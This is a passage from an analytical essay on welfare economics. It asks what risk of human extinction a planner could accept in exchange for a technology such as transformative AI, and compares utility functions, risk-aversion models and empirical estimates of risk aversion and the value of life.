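which is 31% if k is 0.1 and 4.5% if k is 0.5. These values of k apply to one year's utility. If U were the whole future discounted at 2% a year, it would be 50 times as large, and k would have to be 50 times smaller to give the same cutoffs.

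The second function also caps the value of wealth, which log utility alone does not do. For infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 100% to 55% with k = 0.1 and to 5% with k = 0.5. In a one-time gamble, log utility combined with this function is equivalent to CRRA utility with γ = 1 + k and a higher value of life, so a planner with k = 0.5 makes the same choices as one with γ = 1.5 and v = 38.

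This may count the same caution twice. The estimate v = 6 comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If those people are averse to risk in their own lifetime welfare, their payments already reflect it. Refitting the function so that they would still pay the same amount gives cutoffs of 38% and 23%, instead of 31% and 4.5%. The lower pair makes sense only if the planner is averse to risk and the individuals are not. A planner could accept people's own valuation of their safety and still be averse to risk in total welfare, because independent deaths hardly affect the total in a large society.

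### Risk aversion in a model of climate collapse

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, apply a function of this kind to climate change. In their model, greenhouse gases raise the yearly risk of an irreversible collapse, after which consumption falls by about 85% and nothing people did beforehand makes any difference. They compare two planners, both with a γ of 2.1. The standard planner gives future welfare 1.5% less weight each year just because it comes later. The risk-averse planner does not discount future welfare in this way, but applies the second concave function to the welfare that accumulates before the collapse.

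Both planners discount the future. The risk-averse planner does so because a collapse might prevent later generations from enjoying what earlier ones save, and she particularly wants to avoid outcomes in which total welfare is low. Bommier and colleagues choose her risk aversion so that both planners would save and invest in almost the same way if emissions did not affect the danger of a collapse. We therefore cannot tell from market interest rates which planner better describes society.

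The two planners choose very different policies when emissions affect the risk. In the low-risk case, the yearly risk from emissions is 0.01% when greenhouse gases reach three times their pre-industrial level. The standard planner barely changes course, while the risk-averse planner keeps the concentration below twice the pre-industrial level. In the high-risk case, the risk is 100 times as great. The risk-averse planner immediately gives up around 40% of output to cut emissions, while the standard planner waits some years before adopting cleaner technology. The standard planner's path in the high-risk case is close to the risk-averse planner's path in the low-risk case. Bommier and colleagues therefore conclude that switching from the standard planner to the risk-averse one has about the same effect as multiplying the risk by 100.

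#### How much of the effect comes from risk aversion

The comparison changes two things at once, because the risk-averse planner also has no impatience. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse is μ, the rate of impatience is θ, and consumption is constant. The present consumption worth giving up to reduce the risk is then proportional to 1/(μ + θ) for the standard planner and to 1/μ for the risk-averse planner. The second expression does not depend on the degree of risk aversion. A standard planner with no impatience would give up the same amount as the risk-averse planner.

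Risk aversion cancels out because it makes further welfare count for less in worlds that last a long time, which reduces the value of preventing a collapse and the loss from giving up some consumption by the same proportion. The simulations are consistent with this. When Bommier and colleagues lower the standard planner's impatience to 0.1% a year and refit the other planner to match, the two choose similar policies, mostly because the standard planner has become much stricter. The hundredfold effect is therefore better evidence about impatience than about risk aversion.

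Risk aversion does not cancel in a gamble on permanently higher consumption. With these preferences and constant consumption before and after the gamble, the cutoff is the standard one multiplied by

μ/(μ + θ),

where θ is now the discounting that risk aversion produces. If θ is 1.5% and the yearly background risk μ is 1%, the 43% cutoff for a hundredfold rise falls to 17%. With a background risk of 0.1%, it falls to 2.7%. With the 0.001% that Bommier and colleagues assume for natural causes, it falls to about one in 3,500.

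The last figure is so low because humanity's expected future is so long that the planner's objective is already 99.9% of the way to its ceiling. Growiec and Prettner's planner with γ = 2 is in a similar position, because she thinks people today are almost as well off as anyone could be. In both cases, the small cutoff depends on extending a convenient function far beyond the evidence used to fit it. Interest rates reflect how people trade consumption between dates, but impatience could explain the same rates, and the cutoff would then stay at 43%.

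Bommier and colleagues avoid the Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences that Growiec and Prettner suggest, because these can violate monotonicity. A planner with such preferences may choose an option that turns out worse than an alternative whatever happens.

### A 10% chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of 10%

Jones's planner is indifferent between these two disasters, but a planner who is averse to risk in total welfare prefers the certain loss. With v = 6, she considers a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 13% of the population if k = 0.1, and 36% if k = 0.5.

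Economists call this preference catastrophe avoidance. Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn defined it in the 1980s. Bommier and colleagues report that both regard it as the natural assumption, as do Bommier and Zuber in a 2008 paper. One argument for it is that if two futures have the same expected length, a planner may reasonably prefer the one less likely to end almost at once. Another is that a risk-averse planner can discount the future without unfairly giving people less weight because of when they were born.

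The main argument against risk aversion about total welfare is that it can leave everyone worse off by their own judgement. With k = 0.5, the planner would rather let 30% of the population, chosen by lottery, die than accept a 10% chance of extinction. This choice would triple each person's risk of death, from 10% to 30%. If people care only about their own survival, they would all object, and the planner would have to answer that total welfare matters in a way none of them feels.

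The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues for the opposite preference, on grounds of equality after the event. If 10% of people die, they suffer a terrible loss that the other 90% escape, but if everyone dies, nobody is worse off than anyone else. Concern for equality therefore need not favour catastrophe avoidance.

Much of the intuition that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population comes from the population's ability to recover from the deaths, not from risk aversion. If recovery takes 50 years and the planner discounts welfare at 2% a year, the certain deaths remove about 6% of the value of the future, while the chance of extinction removes 10% in expectation. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the deaths remove only 0.5%, so the chance of extinction is 20 times as bad, even to a risk-neutral planner. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse because it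 removes all later generations should therefore lower the discount rate or count future births, instead of adding a second concave function.

#### Births as insurance

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner make the role of births explicit. They ask how fast people would discount the future if their only reason were that someone may not be alive to enjoy it. A selfish person adds her own yearly risk of death to the yearly risk of extinction and treats the two alike. For a person who values the welfare of her whole family line, births can replace the dead, so if births and deaths balance, she discounts only for the risk of extinction.

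Suppose 1% of people die each year and the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%. If the extinction risk doubles to 0.2%, the future loses about 8% of its value for the selfish person but half its value for the person who cares about her family line. If instead an extra 0.1% of people died ordinary deaths each year and births rose to match, her valuation would not change. Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a gene, which lies between these two because a child carries only half of each parent's genes.

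*The Paradox of Doom* argues that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. This is true of a measure that cuts the risk by a fixed amount. If people discount welfare at 2% a year for other reasons, lowering the yearly extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 2.4 years of present welfare when the risk starts at 0.1%, but only 1.1 years when it starts at 1%. A measure that removes the whole risk is instead worth more when the risk is higher, rising from 2.4 years for a risk of 0.1% to nearly 17 years for a risk of 1%. The paper allows an exception for measures that people believe will work, which matters because people who discover that a danger is larger often find that they can also remove more of it.

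### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak models caution by changing the weights on probabilities instead of the value of outcomes. Her planner starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome. For each better outcome, the planner adds the improvement in utility over the next-worst outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of one quarter, and a 1% chance gets a weight of one in 10,000.

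In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) illustrates the theory's appeal with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With the utility of winning nothing set to zero, expected utility theory can explain the first choice only if the utility of $5 million is less than 1.1 times that of $1 million, and the second only if it is more. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted theory can explain both choices if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.2 and 3 times that of $1 million.

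Another explanation of these choices, which Mogensen traces to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, is that people expect to regret turning down a guaranteed million if they end up with nothing. If so, the choices are poor evidence about what risk of extinction is acceptable, because nobody would survive extinction to regret taking the risk.

In the gamble on a hundredfold rise in consumption, extinction is the worst outcome and counts as zero. The planner has a probability of 1 − p of gaining 10.6, so with r(p) = p² the cutoff satisfies

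(1 − p\*)² × 10.6 = 6,

which gives 25% instead of 43%. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. If r(p) is a power of p, that limit is an exponent of about 2.6, and the cutoff is 20%.

The table applies both kinds of risk aversion to the same gamble, with v = 6.

| Attitude to risk in welfare | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
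|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Second concave function, k = 0.1 | 31% | 10% | 6% |
| Second concave function, k = 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Buchak, r(p) = p² | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Buchak, near her limit of reasonable caution | 20% | 6% | 3% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the cutoff more than even the most cautious version of Buchak's theory does. The second concave function can lower it much further, but there is no agreed limit on k and little direct evidence for it.

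### When extinction is not the worst outcome

All these calculations assume that survivors have lives worth living. Pettigrew drops that assumption and finds that risk aversion can favour extinction. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives a simple version of the choice, between painless extinction and a future that could contain either a trillion happy lives or a trillion miserable ones.

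Suppose the future is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +2, so a risk-neutral planner prefers it. With r(p) = p², Buchak's planner starts from −10 and adds the possible improvement of 20 multiplied by 0.36. This gives −2.8, so she prefers extinction. She would choose survival only if the chance of a good future were at least 71%. The second concave function gives the same reversal for any k above about 0.04.

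Pettigrew is less pessimistic about the future in his own model. He considers a donor who can give money to prevent extinction or to bring it about peacefully, and who measures value by total human pleasure minus pain. A long happy future lasts a billion years and has a probability of one in 100,000. A long miserable future lasts equally long and is as bad as the happy one is good, but is 100 times less likely. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1%, and almost all the remaining probability belongs to futures of moderate value.

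Each donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Donating to prevent extinction raises expected value by about a billion years of extremely happy life, while Pettigrew estimates that the same money might save a hundred children, who would live a total of about 7,000 years. But if r(p) is p to the power of 1.5, the ranking reverses and the donor should support extinction. This is a moderate degree of risk aversion, at which Sheila would accept about 35 birds for certain in place of an even chance of 100.

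The reversal happens mainly because the donor gives little weight to the happy future, and only partly because she gives more weight to the miserable one. Raising one in 100,000 to the power of 1.5 makes it about 300 times smaller. The weight of the miserable future, which is the worst outcome, grows by only half. Together these changes turn odds of 100 to 1 in favour of happiness into odds of about 5 to 1 against.

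So the conclusion depends on the happy future being very unlikely in absolute terms. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable future 0.1%, the odds would still be 100 to 1, but the donor would support extinction only with an exponent above about 3, which is beyond Buchak's suggested limit. Pettigrew shows that his result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but the happy future's probability remains one in 100,000 or less in those cases.

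#### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew argues that even a donor who is neutral about risk should choose cautiously, because the choice affects other people. He imagines a climber who leads a roped group and must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. If she falls, they all fall. Five of the eight climbers would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew weakens this rule so that cautious people get extra weight but do not always prevail.

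In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) object that the climber's duty has a simpler explanation, which is that she should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

They add that future people's attitudes to risk may depend on the choice being made. A parent could have one child now, with an uncertain life and a cautious temperament, or a different child later, with a secure life and a taste for risk. Whichever child the parent had would judge, by their own attitude to risk, that the parent should have had the other.

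Mogensen raises a deeper problem about what it means to respect people's attitudes. Suppose a planner gives one person the certain $1 million from Allais's puzzle and another the 10% chance of $5 million, and each prefers what they get to the alternative. If she instead gave each person the alternative, using the same set of lottery tickets, she would pay out the same two prizes whichever ticket came up, though not always to the same people. A planner who looks only at total welfare is therefore indifferent between the two arrangements, even though both people prefer the first.

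To respect people's preferences, the planner must work out how good the gamble is for each person and then combine the results. Mogensen argues that the first step is impossible for people who would exist only in some outcomes, because the gamble as a whole has no value for them. Pettigrew's planner avoids this problem by combining everyone's welfare first, but then she no longer respects their attitudes in the sense that motivated the argument.

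Mogensen's objection does not apply to people already alive, since they exist whatever happens. If they all used r(p) = p² for their own lives, each would accept a risk of up to 25% for a hundredfold rise in consumption, and a planner could respect that choice. His objection also doesn't rule out a donor who is cautious by her own conviction and doesn't claim to represent future people.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last objection applies to that donor too. If she fears a long miserable future, she could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Moving probability from a miserable future to a happy one is better than moving the same amount to extinction, whatever her attitude to risk. Extinction would be a better goal only if it were much easier to achieve, and peaceful extinction would need everyone on Earth to cooperate. War or engineered disease could instead leave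 survivors in the miserable future she wanted to prevent.

Pettigrew considers part of this reply. If both donations also made the better futures more likely relative to the miserable one, preventing extinction would soon become the better choice with an exponent of 1.5, but with an exponent of 2 the improvement would have to be very large. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and he expects many readers to reject one of the premises rather than accept the result.

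#### What this means for the cutoff

A risk-averse planner may also accept a higher chance of extinction from a technology than a risk-neutral planner would. Suppose that the future without the technology is worth +10 with a probability of 80% and −10 with a probability of 20%. The technology either kills everyone or guarantees the good future. A risk-neutral planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 40%. A risk-averse planner with r(p) = p² would accept up to 47%, because the technology removes the worst outcome. If the technology itself could produce the miserable future, risk aversion would make her less willing to use it.

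More risk aversion therefore reliably lowers the cutoff only if extinction is the worst outcome in the model. The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner meet this condition because consumption never falls below the zero point. If a model includes outcomes worse than extinction, whether more risk aversion favours the technology depends on how likely those outcomes are under each option.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

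So far the planner knows the probability of extinction, but in practice she would have only a range of estimates. In a single gamble, this makes no difference to any of the planners above, because equal chances that the risk is 1% or 9% amount to a 5% risk. Uncertainty matters more when she chooses how long to use a technology. Jones considers yearly risks of 1% and 2% both plausible in his first model. With log utility, the best period of use is 40 years at 1% and zero at 2%. If she thinks the two rates equally likely and must fix the period in advance, she should choose about seven and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 11%. A planner who prepared for the worst plausible rate, as in the approach to ambiguity that Lashkari discusses, would never start. Her answer would depend on the highest rate she considered plausible. As *The Paradox of Doom* points out, beliefs about extinction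 are speculative because it can happen only once and has not happened yet, so she has little experience to go on in setting that limit.

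## Evidence on risk aversion, the value of life and tolerated risk

Most of the calculations so far set v at 6 and compare γ = 1, 2 and 3. The cutoff for a hundredfold rise in consumption falls from 43% to 8% as γ rises from 1 to 3, so it matters which γ describes people best. Economists have estimated γ from working hours, saving, investment and reported happiness. Most estimates are closer to 1 than to 3, but those based on financial choices are higher.

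### What working hours reveal

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, infers γ from how people's working hours respond to changes in wages. Suppose a woman lives entirely on her wages, which permanently rise by 1%. Each hour earns her 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But she is also 1% richer, so each dollar is worth γ% less to her. The value to her of an hour's pay therefore changes by about (1 − γ)%. If γ is 3, an hour's pay is worth 2% less to her even though it buys more, and she should work fewer hours. Studies rarely find that people cut their hours much when this happens.

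Income from other sources weakens the link. In the United States, capital income is about half as large as labour income, so a 1% rise in wages raises total income by only two-thirds of 1%. If hours do not respond to wages, γ is therefore 1.5 instead of 1. The link would also be weaker if people got more out of consumption while working, since they might then keep working even with a high γ. Chetty limits how large this effect could be using studies of people who lose their jobs, become disabled or retire. Their spending typically falls by less than 15%, partly because they lack insurance.

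Chetty uses 33 sets of published estimates to calculate an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. Allowing for the strongest plausible link between work and consumption raises the average to 0.97.

The highest values of γ come from long-run trends. Over the past century wages rose and hours gradually fell, which suggests that the wish to work less when richer was up to a third stronger than the incentive to work more for higher pay. That alone gives a γ of just under 2. Chetty's formula gives about 2.6 when this is combined with the strongest link between work and consumption. So γ = 2 is at the edge of the range supported by this evidence, and γ = 3 is outside it.

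### Saving and investment

People who dislike risk should demand a higher return on assets that do badly when their consumption falls. Economists use this relationship to estimate γ from data on consumption and asset returns. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. The average is 23 and the median is 3.8, so a few very large estimates raise the average substantially.

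Selective publication also inflates the estimates. A study with noisy data needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, and researchers tend not to publish estimates that are insignificant or have the wrong sign. Elminejad and colleagues therefore use the relationship between the size and precision of the estimates to work out what the average would be without this selection. The corrected average is 1 for economics studies and between 2 and 7 for finance studies, depending on the correction method. The published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), reports the same figures.

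Economists often assume much higher values in their models. In 200 papers that assume a value instead of estimating one, the median is 6 and the most common choice is 10, often because the modeller needs a large number to explain the high returns on shares. Jones's range of 1 to 3 is therefore low compared with the values used in financial modelling, but not compared with the corrected estimates.

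Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating an average of 1 as support for log utility. They include only studies that separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to move consumption between years. An earlier survey of estimates found that people are rather unwilling to move consumption. For CRRA utility to match that behaviour, γ has to be about 3, so log utility, in which γ is 1, fits only people's attitude to risk.

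In Jones's second model, a γ of 1 gives a cutoff of 36% for growth of 10% instead of 2%, while a γ of 3 gives 1.9%. One argument for using 3 is that the model compares consumption across time, weighing rich years in the future against ordinary years now. But people may be slow to shift consumption over time for other reasons. Chetty notes that people with settled habits are reluctant to change their spending for short periods. Such people could still benefit greatly from being permanently richer.

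### Happiness and income

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, inferred utility from people's reports of their own happiness rather than from their choices. They combined six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Respondents rated their happiness or satisfaction with life, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. They then tested values of γ from 0 to 3 to find the one that best fitted the relationship between income and happiness, allowing for age, sex, education, marital status and employment.

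These surveys are the most consistent source of evidence on γ. The best value was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey, and the combined estimate is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). Results were similar for men and women, younger and older people, and people with more or less education.

The method assumes that a step from 4 to 5 on the scale represents the same gain in utility as a step from 8 to 9. If steps near the top represent larger gains, happiness will seem to level off faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this in surveys that questioned the same people every year, because happier people's answers varied less from year to year. Correcting for it lowers the combined estimate only from 1.26 to 1.24.

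For many purposes, a γ of 1.26 is close enough to 1. The textbook *Wellbeing* cites this research and treats wellbeing as a linear function of the logarithm of income. The same approximation would be a serious mistake in an extinction model with infinite consumption. In that case, with v = 6, the cutoff is 100% if γ is 1 and 39% if γ is 1.26. If consumption only doubles, the cutoffs are 10.4% and 9.6%.

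Economists' recommendations fall in the same range. In 2014, researchers asked economists who had published on discounting what γ governments should use to evaluate very long-term projects. The 173 answers ranged from 0 to 5, with an average of 1.35 and a median of 1. These answers add little independent evidence about how people value consumption, because they are judgements about policy and many respondents were probably thinking about fairness between generations instead of risk.

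### The value of life and how it changes with income

The US Department of Transportation (2021) publishes the value of a statistical life it uses to evaluate its own rules. The latest figure, in effect since 20 March 2026, is $14.2 million for the base year 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones used $10 million, but v also depends on consumption. Spread over 40 years, $14.2 million comes to $355,000 a year, 6.3 times the $56,000 of annual consumption Jones assumes in his 2025 paper. With a 3% discount rate, v is again nearly 11. The higher official figure is therefore little reason to change v.

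We can check γ against how the value of life varies between richer and poorer people. Lashkari derived his range for γ from the rule that a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a life by γ + 1/v per cent, because u(c) rises by 1/v per cent and u′(c) falls by γ per cent. With v = 6, this income elasticity is 1.17 for γ = 1, 2.17 for γ = 2 and 3.17 for γ = 3. Kaplow (2005) points out in *The Value of a Statistical Life* that estimates from labour and product markets are only 0.5 to 0.6. The studies Lashkari cites in his discussion of Jones give estimates of up to 1, still less than half the figure for γ = 2.

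The table shows the size of the disagreement, using the same utility functions as before and an assumed value of $10 million for the average person's life. The last row uses an elasticity of 0.55, the middle of Kaplow's range.

| | Half the average consumption | Average | Twice the average consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | $4.4 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| γ = 2 | $2.1 million | $10 million | $43 million |
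| γ = 3 | $0.9 million | $10 million | $85 million |
| Elasticity of 0.55 | $6.8 million | $10 million | $15 million |

If γ were 3, someone with twice the average consumption would pay 90 times as much for the same small gain in safety as someone with half the average. The estimated elasticity implies that she would pay little more than twice as much.

Changing v cannot remove the conflict, because 1/v is positive whenever life is worth living, so the elasticity is always greater than γ. An elasticity of 0.55 therefore requires a γ below 0.55, or about 0.38 if v = 6. This is why Kaplow finds that even a γ slightly below 1 is hard to reconcile with the evidence.

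### Which assumption should give way

A γ of about 0.4 would fit the low elasticities, but it conflicts with the evidence on working hours and happiness. If γ were that low, people would want to work noticeably longer as their wages rose, whereas hours have fallen over the past century. A γ of 0.4 is also far below the confidence interval from the happiness surveys.

Errors in measured income could make the estimated elasticities too low. A worker's pay in one year is a poor measure of her lifetime income, and if half of the variation in measured income is temporary or due to measurement error, the estimated elasticity will typically be about half the true one. An estimate of 0.55 would then be consistent with a γ of roughly 1. For it to be consistent with γ = 2, about three-quarters of the variation would have to be temporary or due to error, which is much less plausible.

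The high estimates of γ from finance may also measure something other than how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. People may dislike losses for their own sake, or may have commitments such as mortgages that make a sudden fall in income especially painful. Chetty reaches a similar conclusion from data on working hours.

This last explanation is the most convincing, because the extinction models use γ only to measure how much survivors gain from extra consumption. Evidence about that gain should count more than evidence about shares and insurance. Working hours and reported happiness are the most direct evidence, and they suggest a γ between about 0.7 and 1.3. At the lower end, the elasticity of the value of life is about 0.9, within the range Lashkari reports. The main evidence against such a low γ is people's reluctance to move consumption between years.

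The next table shows what each kind of evidence would imply for the acceptable risk of extinction, with v = 6 throughout. The third column gives the one-period cutoff for a hundredfold rise in consumption, and the fourth uses Jones's second model, with growth of 10% a year instead of 2%.

| Evidence | γ | Hundredfold rise | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of life at different incomes (Kaplow) | 0.3–0.4 | 79–84% | any risk short of certainty |
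| Working hours (Chetty) | 0.71 | 62% | any risk short of certainty |
| Working hours, with the strongest link to consumption | 0.97 | 45% | 41% |
| Saving and investment, economics (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 43% | 36% |
| Reported happiness (Layard and colleagues) | 1.26 | 31% | 17% |
| Economists' average recommendation | 1.35 | 28% | 14% |
| Saving and investment, finance (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2–7 | 3–14% | 0.3–4.9% |
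| Moving consumption between years | 3 | 8% | 1.9% |

The entries that read "any risk short of certainty" occur because welfare is infinite when γ is below 0.8 and consumption grows by 10% a year forever. They are a reason to distrust the model's assumption of endless growth rather than to accept near-certain extinction.

Growiec and Prettner describe their values of γ above 1 as realistic and call unbounded utility "counterfactual". They also claim that only unbounded utility can overturn their result that the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI. Several estimates of γ are at or below 1, so the evidence does not support their confidence that utility is bounded. The claim also depends on their high value of life. Utility is bounded when γ = 1.26, but if v is 6, their growth and discount rates give a cutoff of 26%.

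### Why ordinary incomes cannot settle the question

Happiness surveys provide very little evidence about the rich. Layard and colleagues left out the 5% of people with the highest incomes for their circumstances and the 5% with the lowest, because many of these incomes were probably errors or temporary. They found no clear relationship between income and happiness in either group. Some surveys recorded only income bands, and the researchers assumed that everyone in the top band had an income 1.5 times its lower limit. A person with 50 times the average income would therefore be assigned about the same income as a well-paid doctor.

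Another problem is that the happiness scale stops at 10. Across the six surveys, a doubling of income goes with a rise of about 0.4 points. At that rate, someone who now answers 7 would reach 9.8 after a hundredfold rise in income. A thousandfold rise would take her above 11, which she cannot report, so her answers would have to level off even if her utility did not.

Suppose we knew from the surveys that γ is 1.26 for consumption up to five times today's average. The table shows the cutoffs for five utility functions that are identical up to that point and differ only above it.

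| Above five times today's consumption | Hundredfold rise | Thousandfold rise | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra consumption is worth nothing | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| γ = 3 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| γ = 1.26 | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| γ = 1 | 35% | 44% | 100% |
| γ = 0.7 | 43% | 62% | 100% |

No data on people who consume less than five times the average could distinguish between these functions. Yet their cutoffs for a hundredfold rise in consumption differ by more than a factor of two, and their cutoffs for infinite consumption range from 18% to 100%. The lower cutoffs are more secure than the higher ones, because the gains up to five times today's consumption justify a risk of 18% without any assumption about higher levels.

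Utility could also have a ceiling without a γ above 1, if it were logarithmic up to some very high level of consumption and flat beyond it. If it stopped rising at 50 times today's consumption, no gain in consumption could justify an extinction risk above 39%. If it stopped at 1,000 times, the limit would be 54%. With γ = 2, moving the stopping point from 50 to 1,000 times changes the limit by less than half a percentage point, because nearly all the possible gain in utility comes before consumption reaches 50 times today's level.

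Some people already consume 50 times the American average, or about $2 million a year using Jones's earlier figure. Their spending on safety might show how much that level of consumption improves their lives, but there are few of them, and many became rich by taking unusual risks. Their choices may therefore reflect their character more than the value of wealth to an ordinary person.

### New goods and other people's incomes

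Even a perfect study of today's rich would not show how much people could gain from treatments or experiences that nobody has invented yet, because the rich can buy only what exists. A millionaire in 1870 could not buy antibiotics. A researcher who studied the rich at that time might reasonably have concluded that money had stopped improving their lives, and would have missed most of what later growth made possible.

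New goods could therefore raise the ceiling on utility. With γ = 2 and v = 6, a hundredfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of up to 14%. If new goods also made each year of the survivors' lives worth 50% more, the cutoff would be 43%. The 43% cutoff applies only if nobody would invent the goods without the technology. If the goods and the hundredfold rise in consumption would both arrive after 100 years anyway, the cutoff would be 37% with a discount rate of 2%, and only 4% with a discount rate of 0.1%.

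The history of working hours provides some evidence about how new goods affect the value of extra income. During the past century, living standards rose many times over and new products kept appearing, yet people cut their hours only gradually, so they evidently still found extra income worth working for. The γ of just under 2 that Chetty derives from this trend therefore already includes the effect of new goods. It is a better guide to the effects of growth than a comparison of rich and poor people in a single year, but only if future inventions improve life about as much as past ones did.

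Comparisons with other people's incomes may instead lower the cutoff. Layard and colleagues compare people in the same country at the same time, and note that their evidence cannot explain why average happiness changes so little as countries grow richer. Part of the benefit of a high income may come from having more than one's neighbours, which a technology that enriches everyone cannot provide. If half of the gain in happiness came from relative position, the cutoff for a hundredfold rise at γ = 1.26 would fall from 31% to 18%.

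### The pill experiment

Another approach is to ask people directly what risk of death they would accept. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses an experiment in which participants imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one pill from a pile of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. About half refused when researchers first asked the question in 1998. Both then and in a 2009 repeat, some people said they would refuse however small the chance of picking the deadly pill.

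If the people who refused traded money for risk at a fixed rate, each would value her life at more than $220 trillion. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth 1.4 cents. The average person in the world faces about that much risk every four seconds, based on the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites.

In the models discussed here, the curvature of utility cannot explain the refusals. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, $220,000 spread over 40 years would raise consumption by about 14%. With v = 6, that person would accept a risk of death of about 2% in exchange for the money, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The risk from the pill is 20 million times smaller.

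Blasco and Chichilnisky find utility functions that could explain refusing the pill. They treat life as a sum of money, between $1.7 million and $7 million, that the person owns and may lose. A power function then requires a γ between about 6 and 11. They consider this implausible, because such a person would value a coin toss that pays $100 or $200 at only about $110. But they assume in the coin toss that she owns nothing else, while in the pill calculation they count the value of her life as part of her wealth. If they counted it in both, she would value the coin toss within a cent of $150. Their test therefore does not rule out a high γ. The stronger objection is that the value of life should come from a separate constant in the utility function, as it does in Jones's work.

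No version of expected utility can explain people who refuse $220,000 however small the risk, since it implies that some small enough risk is worth taking for that sum. Chichilnisky's alternative adds a penalty for catastrophe that does not shrink as the catastrophe becomes less likely. For example, a planner might give 90% of the weight to expected utility and 10% to the worst possible outcome. With γ = 2, the planner's cutoff for a hundredfold rise in consumption would be 4.6% instead of 14%, and she would refuse any risk in exchange for doubling consumption.

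This result depends on comparing the technology with a risk-free option. But an asteroid could cause human extinction even if nobody used the technology. The worst possible outcome is then the same under both options, so the penalty applies to both and the cutoff returns to 14%. The same problem affects the pill experiment, because a person who refuses the pill may still die that day. The theory can explain the refusals only if people ignore the danger they already face.

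People who refuse may distrust the offer, fail to picture how small one in a billion is, or object to exchanging a chance of death for money. Real decisions about safer cars and dangerous jobs are better evidence about v, since people live with the consequences. The experiment does show that a government could not expect everyone to agree to an extinction risk just because it was below a calculated cutoff, since half the participants refused to take a far smaller risk, to themselves alone, for several years' income.

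### How the cutoffs compare with expert estimates

Estimates of the danger from AI vary about as much as the cutoffs do. In his newsletter, Richard Hanania describes a 2022 survey in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. He also reports a December 2024 survey on the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, in which a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, half were at or below 10%, and a quarter were 25% or higher. Disempowerment could leave people alive, so the second survey's figures may overstate the risk of extinction alone.

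The quartiles imply an average answer between 9% and 34%, because a quarter of respondents are between 0 and 1%, a quarter between 1% and 10%, a quarter between 10% and 25%, and the rest between 25% and 100%. A planner who gave every respondent equal weight would use that average as the risk in a single gamble. If the technology's only benefit were raising growth to 10%, she would reject it with γ = 2, since her cutoff would be 4.9%. With log utility, she would accept it, because even 34% is below her cutoff of 36%. If the technology also halved the death rate, as in Jones's more optimistic case, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 29%, and her decision would depend on where in the range the average fell.

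There is little reason to weight every respondent equally, though, and the survey answers do not measure quite the risk that the models need. A cutoff applies to the risk if society goes ahead with the technology, but some low forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict it, as a reader of Hanania's newsletter points out. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and sees a 50% chance that nobody will ever build dangerous AI must think the risk is 20% if somebody does build it.
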